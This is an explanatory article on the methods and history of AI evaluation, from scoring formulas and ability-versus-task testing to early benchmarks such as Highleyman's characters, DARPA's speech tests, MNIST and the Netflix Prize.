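# How AI Systems Are Evaluated: From Task Benchmarks to Behavioural Testing

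## What does an evaluation of an AI system measure?

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any procedure that assigns the system a result, so that people can compare it with other systems, understand it or make decisions about its use. Examples include grading a chatbot on examination questions, proving that a route planner always returns the shortest route, and counting how often a model flatters its users. Some results now have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and evaluation is used to find out which models have them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same law also uses the word "evaluation" for a different task, the search for risks in a model.

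### Intelligence or tasks

The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), defined the field as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". By that definition, an evaluator should measure how intelligent a machine is, but McCarthy offered few ways to do so. He described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and acknowledged that nobody could yet define it without referring to people. He also thought IQ scores were nearly useless for programs. For example, the length of the digit sequence a child can repeat back correlates well with the child's other abilities, but the same task is trivial for even a very limited computer.

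Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, defined AI more practically in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. An evaluator can apply this definition directly by choosing a task that takes intelligence in a person, such as translating a letter or playing chess, giving it to the machine and scoring the outcome. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues that most AI research fits Minsky's definition better than McCarthy's, and that this is why researchers routinely score performance on tasks but seldom try to measure intelligence.

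The drawback is that a machine may do the task without the abilities a person would need for it. People often then stop regarding the task as an AI problem, which is known as the "AI effect". McCarthy complained that chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding. He compared this to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races. Hernández-Orallo adds that a task score often measures the researchers more than the machine, since they build so much of their own knowledge into the machine. On this view, the team behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

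### Problems, results and weights

In Hernández-Orallo's formal model of task scoring, *M* is the set of problems that make up the task, *R*(π, μ) is the result that a system π obtains on a problem μ, and the weighting *p* sets how much each problem counts, with the weights adding up to 1. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the model with mazes. *M* is a collection of mazes of various sizes and layouts, *R* is 1 if the system reaches the goal in time and 0 otherwise, and *p* reflects how often each sort of maze comes up or how much the evaluator cares about it. Many systems respond differently to the same problem on different occasions, so the evaluator uses the expected result, 𝔼[*R*], which is the average over many attempts.

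Someone then has to reduce a whole set of results to one number. The usual choice is average-case performance, the weighted mean:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

Worst-case performance is the lowest expected result on any problem in the set, and best-case performance is the highest:

$$\Phi_{min}(\pi, M) = \min_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)] \qquad \Phi_{max}(\pi, M) = \max_{\mu \in M} \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

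The choice can reverse a verdict. Take two imaginary office assistants, A and B, with results between 0 and 1 on translation, summarising and arithmetic:

| | Translation | Summarising | Arithmetic | Average, equal weights | Worst case | Average, arithmetic weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

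A leads with equal weights, 0.70 to 0.67, but B leads on the lowest task score, 0.6 to 0.3. If the office mostly needs arithmetic, it might give arithmetic a weight of 0.6 and the other two tasks 0.2 each. A's average is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, and B's is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If translation and summarising share the remaining weight equally, B leads whenever arithmetic has a weight above 0.4. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each task matters before we can say which system is better.

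Evaluators do not always decide openly how much each kind of problem should count. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to many systems so that they can compare the results. If the score is a plain average, each kind of problem counts in proportion to how many the builders happened to collect. Hernández-Orallo warns of a worse case, in which researchers choose the problems used to test their own method, so the average they report is closer to a best case. A problem scored out of 10,000 will also dominate the total over one scored out of 1 unless the evaluator rescales them.

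One system can be better than another, but only relative to some weighting of problems. The no-free-lunch theorems state that, under certain weightings, no method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Hernández-Orallo replies that this doesn't make rankings pointless, because the theorems require an implausible *p*, one under which, for instance, a problem and its opposite are equally likely. Real problems come from physical processes and living creatures, which have regularities that a good method can exploit.

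Even a sensibly weighted average doesn't show the pattern of successes and failures. Burden imagines a version of Deep Blue that defeats the world champion and then loses to an amateur. Its average score might look respectable, but it would be unclear whether to call it good at chess.

### Two kinds of evidence

The model does not specify how the evaluator finds *R*. In white-box evaluation, the evaluator infers *R* by inspecting the system's program, mathematics or internal states. For example, an evaluator can work out whether a noughts and crosses algorithm plays perfectly by analysing the algorithm, without watching any games. Such a proof can cover every problem in *M*, including those that nobody will ever run, but the evaluator must understand the system well enough to reason about it. In black-box, or behavioural, evaluation, the evaluator gives the system inputs and judges it only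 by what it does. As AI systems grew more complicated and less predictable, evaluators relied increasingly on behaviour.

For present-day models, "black-box" and "white-box" also describe how much of a system a developer lets an outsider see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs, and grey-box access as a view of some limited internal information. White-box access covers the full system, including the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the model computes as it runs). An auditor with white-box access may still use a black-box method and only ask the model questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that black-box testing is also practical, because an auditor who ignores the inner workings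 can use one standard procedure for many different systems.

Burden and colleagues use "evaluation" only for work that measures behaviour directly. This excludes interpretability research, which tries to understand what goes on inside a model. The wider sense of the term includes both kinds of work, which makes it possible to ask what each can establish.

Benchmarks are black-box tests, but they are only one of three kinds in Hernández-Orallo's classification:

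- Human discrimination: people judge the system, or serve as the standard of comparison. In the Turing Test a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
- Problem benchmarks: the system works through a set of problems and receives a score.
- Peer confrontation: systems play matches against one another. The result, such as an Elo rating in chess, is relative to the other participants.

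### Tasks, abilities and propensities

Evaluations differ in what they measure, as well as in the kind of evidence they use. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a specified task or set of tasks. Ability-oriented evaluation measures the general capacities that a system brings to tasks, including tasks it was not built for. Hernández-Orallo recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones.

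Burden, who calls the ability-oriented approach "capability-oriented", uses the mazes to show the difference. A task-oriented evaluator reports that a system solved, say, 80% of the mazes in the test. An ability-oriented evaluator reports a property of the system, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a hundred easy mazes to the test would raise the percentage but should not change the ability. The ability is more useful to know, but it is much harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. The evaluator has to infer it from performance, and needs to know what makes one maze harder than another.

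*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A model may fail a test because it lacks the capability or because the prompt was too poorly written to elicit it. Evaluators therefore usually take "capability" to mean what a system can do when set up and prompted to do its best.

A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to jobs but favours one gender or age group. It produces poor allocations although it is capable of optimal ones, and a test of its planning skill that doesn't involve gender or age would miss the fault. The paper also points out that more of a capability does not make success less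 likely, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, a system might choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system picks the chance of $500 and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so only a system with a moderate aversion to risk picks the $30 option, which has the highest average value. A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism.

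A translation benchmark gives black-box evidence about a task, while a proof that an algorithm always finds the shortest route gives white-box evidence about a task. An IQ-style test is black-box and is meant to measure an ability, but it may not measure that ability in a machine. Burden notes that programs have outscored most people since the 1990s on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of reasoning, and that one can easily imagine a program that solves the matrices perfectly and can do nothing else. The test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property its makers claim, was established for people and does not automatically carry over to machines.

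Safety tests are usually black-box too, but they differ in what they measure. Some test a capability, such as whether a model can write malicious software at all, while others test a propensity, such as whether it will do so during ordinary work. Burden criticises research on "dangerous capabilities" for often conflating the two, and observes that most people are capable of much harm that they never do.

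Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers into six research traditions, which combine these elements in different ways. Benchmarking, whose main purpose is to compare systems, accounts for 57% of the papers. Another 14% are exploratory studies, in which researchers test a hypothesis about how a system arrives at its answers, and 12% are "construct-oriented" work, in which they infer underlying abilities or traits from patterns of results. Researchers in the "evals" tradition (10%) look for unsafe behaviour, often through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke it. Engineers of safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars use test, evaluation, verification and validation (8%) to seek guarantees about how badly a system can fail. Trials of what happens when people use AI make up only 3%. The shares are a rough guide, since Burden's team picked papers for variety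 and counted a few twice.

### Ranking, level and fitness for use

According to Hernández-Orallo, the purpose of evaluation is to "certify and foster progress". Certifying progress means showing that a system ranks above others, has reached a stated level, or is fit for a stated use. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but people easily move from one to another without it.

Ranking AI systems requires the least from an evaluation. If two systems face the same problems under the same conditions and one scores 80% and the other 50%, the higher scorer is probably better, as Burden says. But if the problems were all trivial, neither system is any good. And if both score 99%, the test may be too easy to reveal a difference between them.

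To certify a level of ability, an evaluator needs a scale that does not depend on who else took the test. Psychologists often estimate a question's difficulty from how many people get it wrong. For AI, the corresponding population is a set of models that changes from month to month, a reference point that *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes as "very volatile". Evaluators can instead define levels by what the problems demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this, so its ability levels do not depend on any particular population of systems.

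Some grades that sound absolute depend partly on how other models score. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, awards grades such as "Good". The standard for "Good" is the second-best score among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. At least two of these models are therefore certain to earn "Good" or better. The standard is likely to rise as small open models improve, so the same grade may represent different rates of unsafe answers in different years.

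Burden argues that anyone who calls a system "fit for purpose" is predicting that it will perform acceptably on new cases. The two office assistants show that the higher-ranked system may not be the suitable one. If the office needs at least 0.5 on every task, B is suitable and A is not, although A has the higher equal-weight average. If it needs at least 0.8 on every task, neither is suitable. Both conclusions assume that the office's own work resembles the test.

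Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how many such assumptions a typical approval contains. A model scores well on a set of questions, and someone takes the score as evidence of general reasoning. A company builds a product on the model and expects it to do professional work, with human reviewers to catch mistakes, and a manager authorises its use on that expectation. The score records only the model's answers to the questions. Even if separate studies support each later step, the conclusion may not follow, because one study may be of "legal reasoning" in a bare model and another of memos that lawyers have reviewed. Reynolds therefore agrees with a long tradition in educational testing that validity is a property of a particular interpretation and use of a score, not of the test alone. Reynolds's real example is legal research tools that look up documents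 before they answer. Vendors inferred from this design that the tools would not invent things, and advertised them as free of hallucinations. When researchers tested the tools' behaviour, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

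## How was AI judged before shared benchmarks, and why did testing replace analysis?

From the 1950s to the mid-1980s, AI researchers had no agreed way of showing that a system worked. Some proved theorems about their programs. Many others demonstrated their programs on examples they had picked themselves. From the late 1950s, a few laboratories working on handwriting recognition tested their methods on the same characters, which they sent one another on punch cards.

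### Proofs about programs

Researchers can prove how a program will perform only if they can describe both the program and the problems it has to solve exactly. Hernández-Orallo notes that they have mostly produced such proofs for problems that require a correct or optimal answer, which leaves only the program's use of time and memory to measure.

The route-finding algorithm A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, is a good example. A* keeps a list of partial routes. For each one, it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* cannot return a route that is longer than necessary on any map. The beginning of the shortest route would still be on the list, with a total no greater than that route's full length, so A* would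 have extended it first.

It does not guarantee that the search will finish quickly. For that, researchers work out complexity bounds, which relate the amount of computation to the size of the problem. A game program that checks every sequence of *d* moves, with *b* legal moves at each turn, has to examine *b*<sup>*d*</sup> final positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the choice, and examines only about 2*b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> final positions when it considers the moves in a favourable order. With ten legal moves at each turn and a lookahead of eight moves, it examines about 20,000 positions instead of 100 million and chooses an equally good move.

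For some games, researchers can prove that a program plays perfectly. Noughts and crosses is small enough to analyse by hand, but checkers (English draughts) has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. In 2007, after computations that had run on and off since 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that neither side can force a win from the opening position. The team first worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces. It then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached stored positions. A program that follows the solution cannot lose. Hernández-Orallo points out that other results in game theory are weaker because they hold only if the evaluator also knows the opponent's algorithm.

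Programs that learn came with guarantees too. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, a machine that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. It multiplied each pixel by a weight, added up the results and chose a class according to whether the total was positive. After each mistake it adjusted the weights. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, recount that Rosenblatt saw in experiments what soon became a theorem: if some setting of the weights separates the two classes perfectly, the Perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes. In its usual form the bound is

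$$\text{number of mistakes} \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

where *R* is the length of the longest input, treated as a vector, and γ is the margin, the distance from the separating boundary to the nearest example. If *R* is 10 and γ is 0.5, the machine makes at most 400 mistakes, however many images it sees.

The guarantee holds only if a flat boundary separates the classes. Nobody could prove that one separates handwritten As from handwritten Bs, because that depends on how people write. To find out how well a Perceptron read handwriting, someone had to test it on samples.

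### Demonstrations

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. Hutchins's *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* collects the front-page headlines that followed, including "Robot translates nimbly". The machine had a vocabulary of 250 words and produced sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal". It translated only the small set of sentences its builders had designed it for.

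Such a demonstration shows a system's best-case performance, as defined in the previous section. It proves that the system can solve the problems presented, which was worth knowing in 1954, when many people doubted that a computer could translate anything. But the audience could not tell how the machine would handle a sentence from a Russian journal.

Publicity about AI often went far beyond the evidence. After the US Navy and Rosenblatt presented the Perceptron to the press in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Researchers could be nearly as optimistic. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recall in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". When promises like these failed, funding agency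 officials found it hard to tell whether there had been any progress.

### Highleyman's characters

Research on character recognition had a similar problem, since each laboratory tested its method on its own samples. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner to compare the methods. They asked 50 people to write the 26 capital letters and ten digits, and stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards as 12-by-12 grids of black or white points.

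One of the first methods Highleyman and Kamentsky tried came from Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning, who had reported reading 78.4% of hand-printed characters correctly. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, report that when Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt the method and ran it on their own characters, it got 19.6% right, while guessing would get about 3%. Bledsoe found this suspiciously low and asked for their data. He then trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first use of a held-out test set, a set of examples kept out of training and used only to score the finished system. After some tuning, Bledsoe got about 40% right, twice what Highleyman and Kamentsky had found and about half the original claim, so both the choice of data and the care taken in applying the method seem to have mattered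 a great deal.

Other laboratories asked for copies. Hardt and Recht give these error rates on the full set of letters and digits:

| Who or what read the characters | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Bledsoe's method | about 60% |
| Matching each character to its nearest training example (Stanford Research Institute) | 47.5% |
| Chao Kong Chow's system (Burroughs Corporation) | 41.7% |
| Stanford Research Institute's best system | 31.7% |
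| People, in an informal test | 15.7% |

For the first time, researchers in different places could rank their methods on the same problems. People misread almost one character in six at 12 by 12 points, which showed that much of the difficulty lay in the data. The ten test writers supplied only 360 characters, so Chow's error rate amounts to 150 mistakes. John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who ran the Stanford Research Institute experiments, concluded that the machines' error rates were "still far too high to be practical" and that the field needed larger and sharper samples.

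Highleyman called the cards an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard, and by 1963 he had left the field. Accounts differ on how far the data spread. Hardt and Recht, who worked partly from citations, guess that there were fewer than 20 copies, while Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, counts more than 50 requests by August 1967. Citations would miss anyone who used the cards but published nothing, so the two figures may be compatible.

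George Nagy, then at IBM, surveyed universities, manufacturers and government laboratories that summer and found a consensus that reference data were "long overdue". A committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) did not advertise its first six data sets until January 1972, and had sold 60 copies by June 1973. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes benchmarks as hibernating throughout the 1970s. The sales suggest that a few people still used them, but no funder or conference required it.

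### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US government had paid for research on machine translation for about a decade. Three of its agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to advise on what to do next.

The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text with no human translation or editing. The committee found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in this sense. The report printed the output of four recent systems on the same Russian article about space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another listed "onion/bow" among the plants because it could not choose between two meanings of a Russian word. The committee compared these translations with the sentences from 1954, which were far more readable, and called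 such early results on simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging".

ALPAC also had measurements from a study by the American Institutes for Research. People who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a human editor had corrected the output, the gaps were 3%, 11% and 13%. But editing removed most of the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, against $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors.

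The evidence was better than the demonstrations had offered, though some of it was unfair. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the committee compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a demonstration system built specifically for the sentences it translated. When 22 translators tried editing machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main report quoted at length from a translator who disliked it. The cost estimates are also shaky. ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, assuming that raw machine output took twice as long to read. If readers are only 21% slower, as in the physics test, the break-even point rises to roughly 80 readers, not counting the cost of what they fail to understand.

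ALPAC's most influential conclusion was its forecast that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Tests of 1964 systems could not establish that. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed with the committee about existing systems but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Funders acted on the forecast anyway. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. He adds that people exaggerate its effect, since Georgetown's project had received nothing after 1963 and a few others continued into the 1970s.

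The committee complained that the government had no reliable way to judge the quality of a translation, and it put practical methods of evaluation first on its list of research to support.

### Pierce on speech recognition

Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In the abstract, reproduced in lecture slides from the IEEE (2021), he concluded that general-purpose recognition "seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition is "severely limited".

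Pierce's scientific argument was that people hear only part of what others say and guess the rest. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective on Pierce's letter, retells its example of a noisy train, where a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. On this argument, a machine that recognised speech in general would need a native speaker's knowledge and intelligence. Pierce accepted that existing machines recognised about 95% of words with a small vocabulary and few speakers, but he saw no economic use for them.

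Pierce was ruder about the researchers' methods. He wrote that they behaved "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In Furui's summary, they had gained experience without doing experiments. Although Pierce ran no experiment himself, his letter helped to stop speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years.

His argument left open whether a machine could manage a topic so narrow that it had little to guess. The next large American programme tried restricting the topic in this way.

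### ARPA's target figures

In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began a five-year programme on speech understanding. A study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell had set its targets. A system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a grammar suited to one limited task. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use at most about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

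In *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the programme's steering committee reported success. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, accepted speech from five speakers, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and got 91% of sentences right.

ARPA nevertheless declined to fund the follow-up that the researchers wanted, and people have argued ever since about whether Harpy met the goal. Five speakers barely counts as the "many" that the goal required. The grammar is a bigger problem, because a recogniser with no grammar has to pick each word from 1,000 candidates, while one whose grammar allows only a few dozen words at each point has a far easier task. Harpy's users had to keep to the sentences its grammar permitted, so 91% accuracy did not mean that it could understand 91% of what people would naturally say. The targets specified the size of the vocabulary but not how tightly the grammar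 could restrict it. The competing teams also worked on different tasks with different grammars, so their scores could not be used to rank them cleanly. DARPA's next speech programme, from 1986, gave the teams common test data.

### Asking for evaluation

Elsewhere in AI, many researchers still published systems without evaluating them. In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe proposed questions that authors should ask about their experiments. Hernández-Orallo quotes several of them. How many examples can the program handle, and do they differ in kind? Should its performance be compared with a standard? What counts as good performance? If the program is supposed to be general, do the test domains represent the whole class? An honest answer to the first question would have made the 1954 demonstration less impressive, and the last question also applies to Harpy.

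Cohen and Howe also urged editors and reviewers to "begin to insist on evaluation", and most now do. Hernández-Orallo cites a survey of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, which found no evaluation in more than 60% of papers from 1987, compared with 20% in 2011. The survey covers only one conference in a specialised field and does not show how well the systems were evaluated.

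### Why testing replaced analysis

Hernández-Orallo argues that researchers moved to behavioural testing because AI systems became more complex and less predictable, with many combining several techniques and behaving partly at random. For instance, a speech system of the 1970s had to combine evidence about sounds, words and grammar, and a mistake about one could lead to mistakes about the others. Researchers could understand each part and still be unable to calculate how often the whole system would fail.

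Learning makes the code even less informative. Training a Perceptron changes its weights, which depend on the examples it has seen, but leaves its program the same. Randomness is a weaker reason to replace analysis with testing, since mathematicians can often calculate the average performance of a program that makes random choices. It mainly means that one trial is not enough.

Complexity does not fully explain why testing replaced analysis. A program that matches a character to its nearest training example takes only a few lines of code, but nobody could have derived its 47.5% error rate from that code without an exact description of handwriting. The rules of checkers fit on a page, but handwriting, speech and Russian prose have no such rules, so even a program that is fully understood has to be tested on samples of them.

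Sampling has a mathematical basis of its own. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which a test score is a good estimate of how a system will do on new cases: the test examples are independent of the system, they are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and there are enough of them. If *R̂* is the error rate on *n* such examples and *R* is the true rate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

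$$P\left(|\hat{R} - R| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 360 examples this gives a margin of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, and halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Highleyman's test characters gave less certainty, because characters by the same writer are not independent. The formula does not depend on how the system works, so an evaluator can apply it to a program that nobody understands. Hardt and Recht remark that if theory offered usable guarantees of performance on new data, there would be little need for held-out tests.

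Replacing analysis with testing meant losing certainty about untried inputs. The proof for A* covers every map, whereas a test covers only the cases in it and, under the conditions above, supports an estimate of average performance on similar ones. It cannot establish the worst case, because the system may fail on an input that wasn't tested. Even if a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 failures a day at a million daily uses.

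## Why did shared benchmarks take over, and why did they work?

After DARPA declined to extend the programme that had produced Harpy, American speech recognition was short of money for about ten years. When DARPA returned to the field in the mid-1980s, its officials wanted a better way to tell good research from bad. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history of DARPA's computing programmes in which managers without technical expertise judged projects by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recall DARPA grants that required no deliverables, and one remembers that the performance metric for a demonstration was "Oh my God it does that?"

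### DARPA's speech tests

DARPA's new speech programme began in 1986. Its teams had to transcribe recorded sentences that the National Bureau of Standards had chosen, and the Bureau wrote the software that counted their mistakes. (The Bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, in 1988.)

Most accounts credit the idea of shared benchmarks to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager. Koch and Peterson write that another manager, Allen Sears, proposed it in 1985 and that Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. The foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop that March, partly supports their account by listing Commander Sears as the programme's manager. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Liberman traces the method to Jelinek's group at IBM, which had worked on speech recognition since 1972 and compared algorithms on fixed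 training and test data.

Researchers call the arrangement the common task framework. It has five parts, and the test of June 1988, which Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, describes, included all of them:

- A defined task: transcribing spoken sentences with a vocabulary of 991 words.
- Shared training data: for systems that had to recognise strangers, recordings of 72 speakers, none of whom appeared in the test.
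- A held-out test set: 300 sentences that no earlier test had used, 25 from each of 12 speakers.
- An agreed metric: the percentage of words wrong, according to the Bureau's software.
- A ranking: the teams reported their results to one another in the same format.

Freiesleben and Zezulka count four parts because they treat the training and test data as one standard dataset. In their modern version, the ranking is a public leaderboard.

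The metric took some work to agree. The software lined up each system's output with the correct transcript and counted substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*). For a transcript of *N* words,

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A system that gets one word of a ten-word sentence wrong, leaves one out and adds one therefore has an error rate of 30%, although it recognised eight of the ten words. The teams also had to agree on what a word was. The system from the company BBN wrote "San Diego" as two words where the standard list had one, so a simple comparison would have marked a correct answer wrong. In a simulation that Pallett reports, the scoring software was accurate for good systems but undercounted the errors of bad ones. When a system inserted as many extra words as the transcript contained, a rate of 100%, the software counted only 73%.

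The rules also removed the ambiguity that had made Harpy's 91% hard to interpret. Each team had to report one result with no grammar and another with a shared grammar. With the shared grammar, the task was about as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words at each point.

Koch and Peterson describe the early contests as an upset. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built from rules about speech, while BBN's system used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states and learns from recordings which sounds each state tends to produce. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's model. In Koch and Peterson's account, BBN won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the next year.

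Pallett's record makes the first result look less clear. In March 1987 BBN tested its system on four speakers whose voices it had trained on. Carnegie Mellon used different sentences and tested on ten speakers new to its system, which is a harder problem. The Bureau did not give all systems exactly the same test until June 1988. By then Carnegie Mellon had itself built a system, SPHINX, on hidden Markov models. This is better evidence than the March 1987 scores that the statistical approach had won.

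In 1987 the organisers also sent people to speak to the two systems in person. The systems did about as well with these visitors as with the recorded speakers, but not as well as with some of the practised speakers laboratories used for demonstrations. The visits took considerable effort, and the organisers dropped them in 1988.

### Why funders and researchers wanted it

Pierce had accused speech researchers of relying on glamour and deceit. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, calls Wayne's method "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and argues that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. An official who knew little about speech could now see whether the error rate had fallen since the previous year. Liberman thinks this proof of gradual progress mattered most, because DARPA could use it to justify steady funding for decades before anyone had a hugely successful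 product.

Researchers were less keen at first, and many complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. They changed their minds once they saw how useful an automatic score was. Church, quoted in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. They could try a change, check the score and keep whatever helped. Liberman adds that a newcomer no longer had to collect data or define a problem before starting work.

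DARPA extended the method to machine translation, text retrieval, summarisation and other language tasks. Liberman concluded in 2010 that many small improvements had made speech recognition and translation quite workable "without any major breakthroughs". Pierce had expected engineers to need a much better science of language first.

### From TIMIT to the Netflix Prize

The speech programme also paid for TIMIT, which is named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences such as "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that". Its makers released a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988, with separate training and test portions, so anyone could run the same test without joining a DARPA project. But 70% of the speakers were men, 92% were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments, so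 a good score was weak evidence of how well a system would recognise other people's speech.

Researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, adopted shared datasets without pressure from a funder. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online for anyone to download. The collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Its most popular dataset contains measurements of 150 irises from three species, and the task is to name the species. Few of its users are interested in irises, but Barocas and colleagues explain that using real data from someone else reassures readers that the researcher did not invent examples to suit the method. Success on several unrelated datasets, they add, suggests that the method is general. Teams that set records in translation from Chinese point out that none of their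 members speak Chinese.

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its usual form. They built it from two NIST collections. NIST had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students, so a poor score might have meant only that students write differently. LeCun's team mixed the two groups before splitting them into new training and test sets. This made comparisons between methods cleaner, but the test no longer measured how well a method works on a new group of writers.

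LeCun kept a leaderboard on a personal website. These are some of the entries from February 1999:

| Method | Error rate on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Matching each digit to its nearest training examples | 5.0% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, a neural network for images, with extra distorted training images | 0.8% |
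| Several LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

Matching each of Highleyman's characters to the nearest training example had given an error rate of 47.5%. Much of the improvement must come from easier data, since MNIST has only ten classes, sharper images and far more examples.

The Netflix Prize brought in the public. In October 2006, Netflix released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given to 17,770 films, and offered $1 million for better predictions of about three million ratings it had withheld. It used half of the withheld ratings to compute a running leaderboard and the other half only to decide the winner, so a team would gain nothing in the final result from tuning its system to the leaderboard, deliberately or not.

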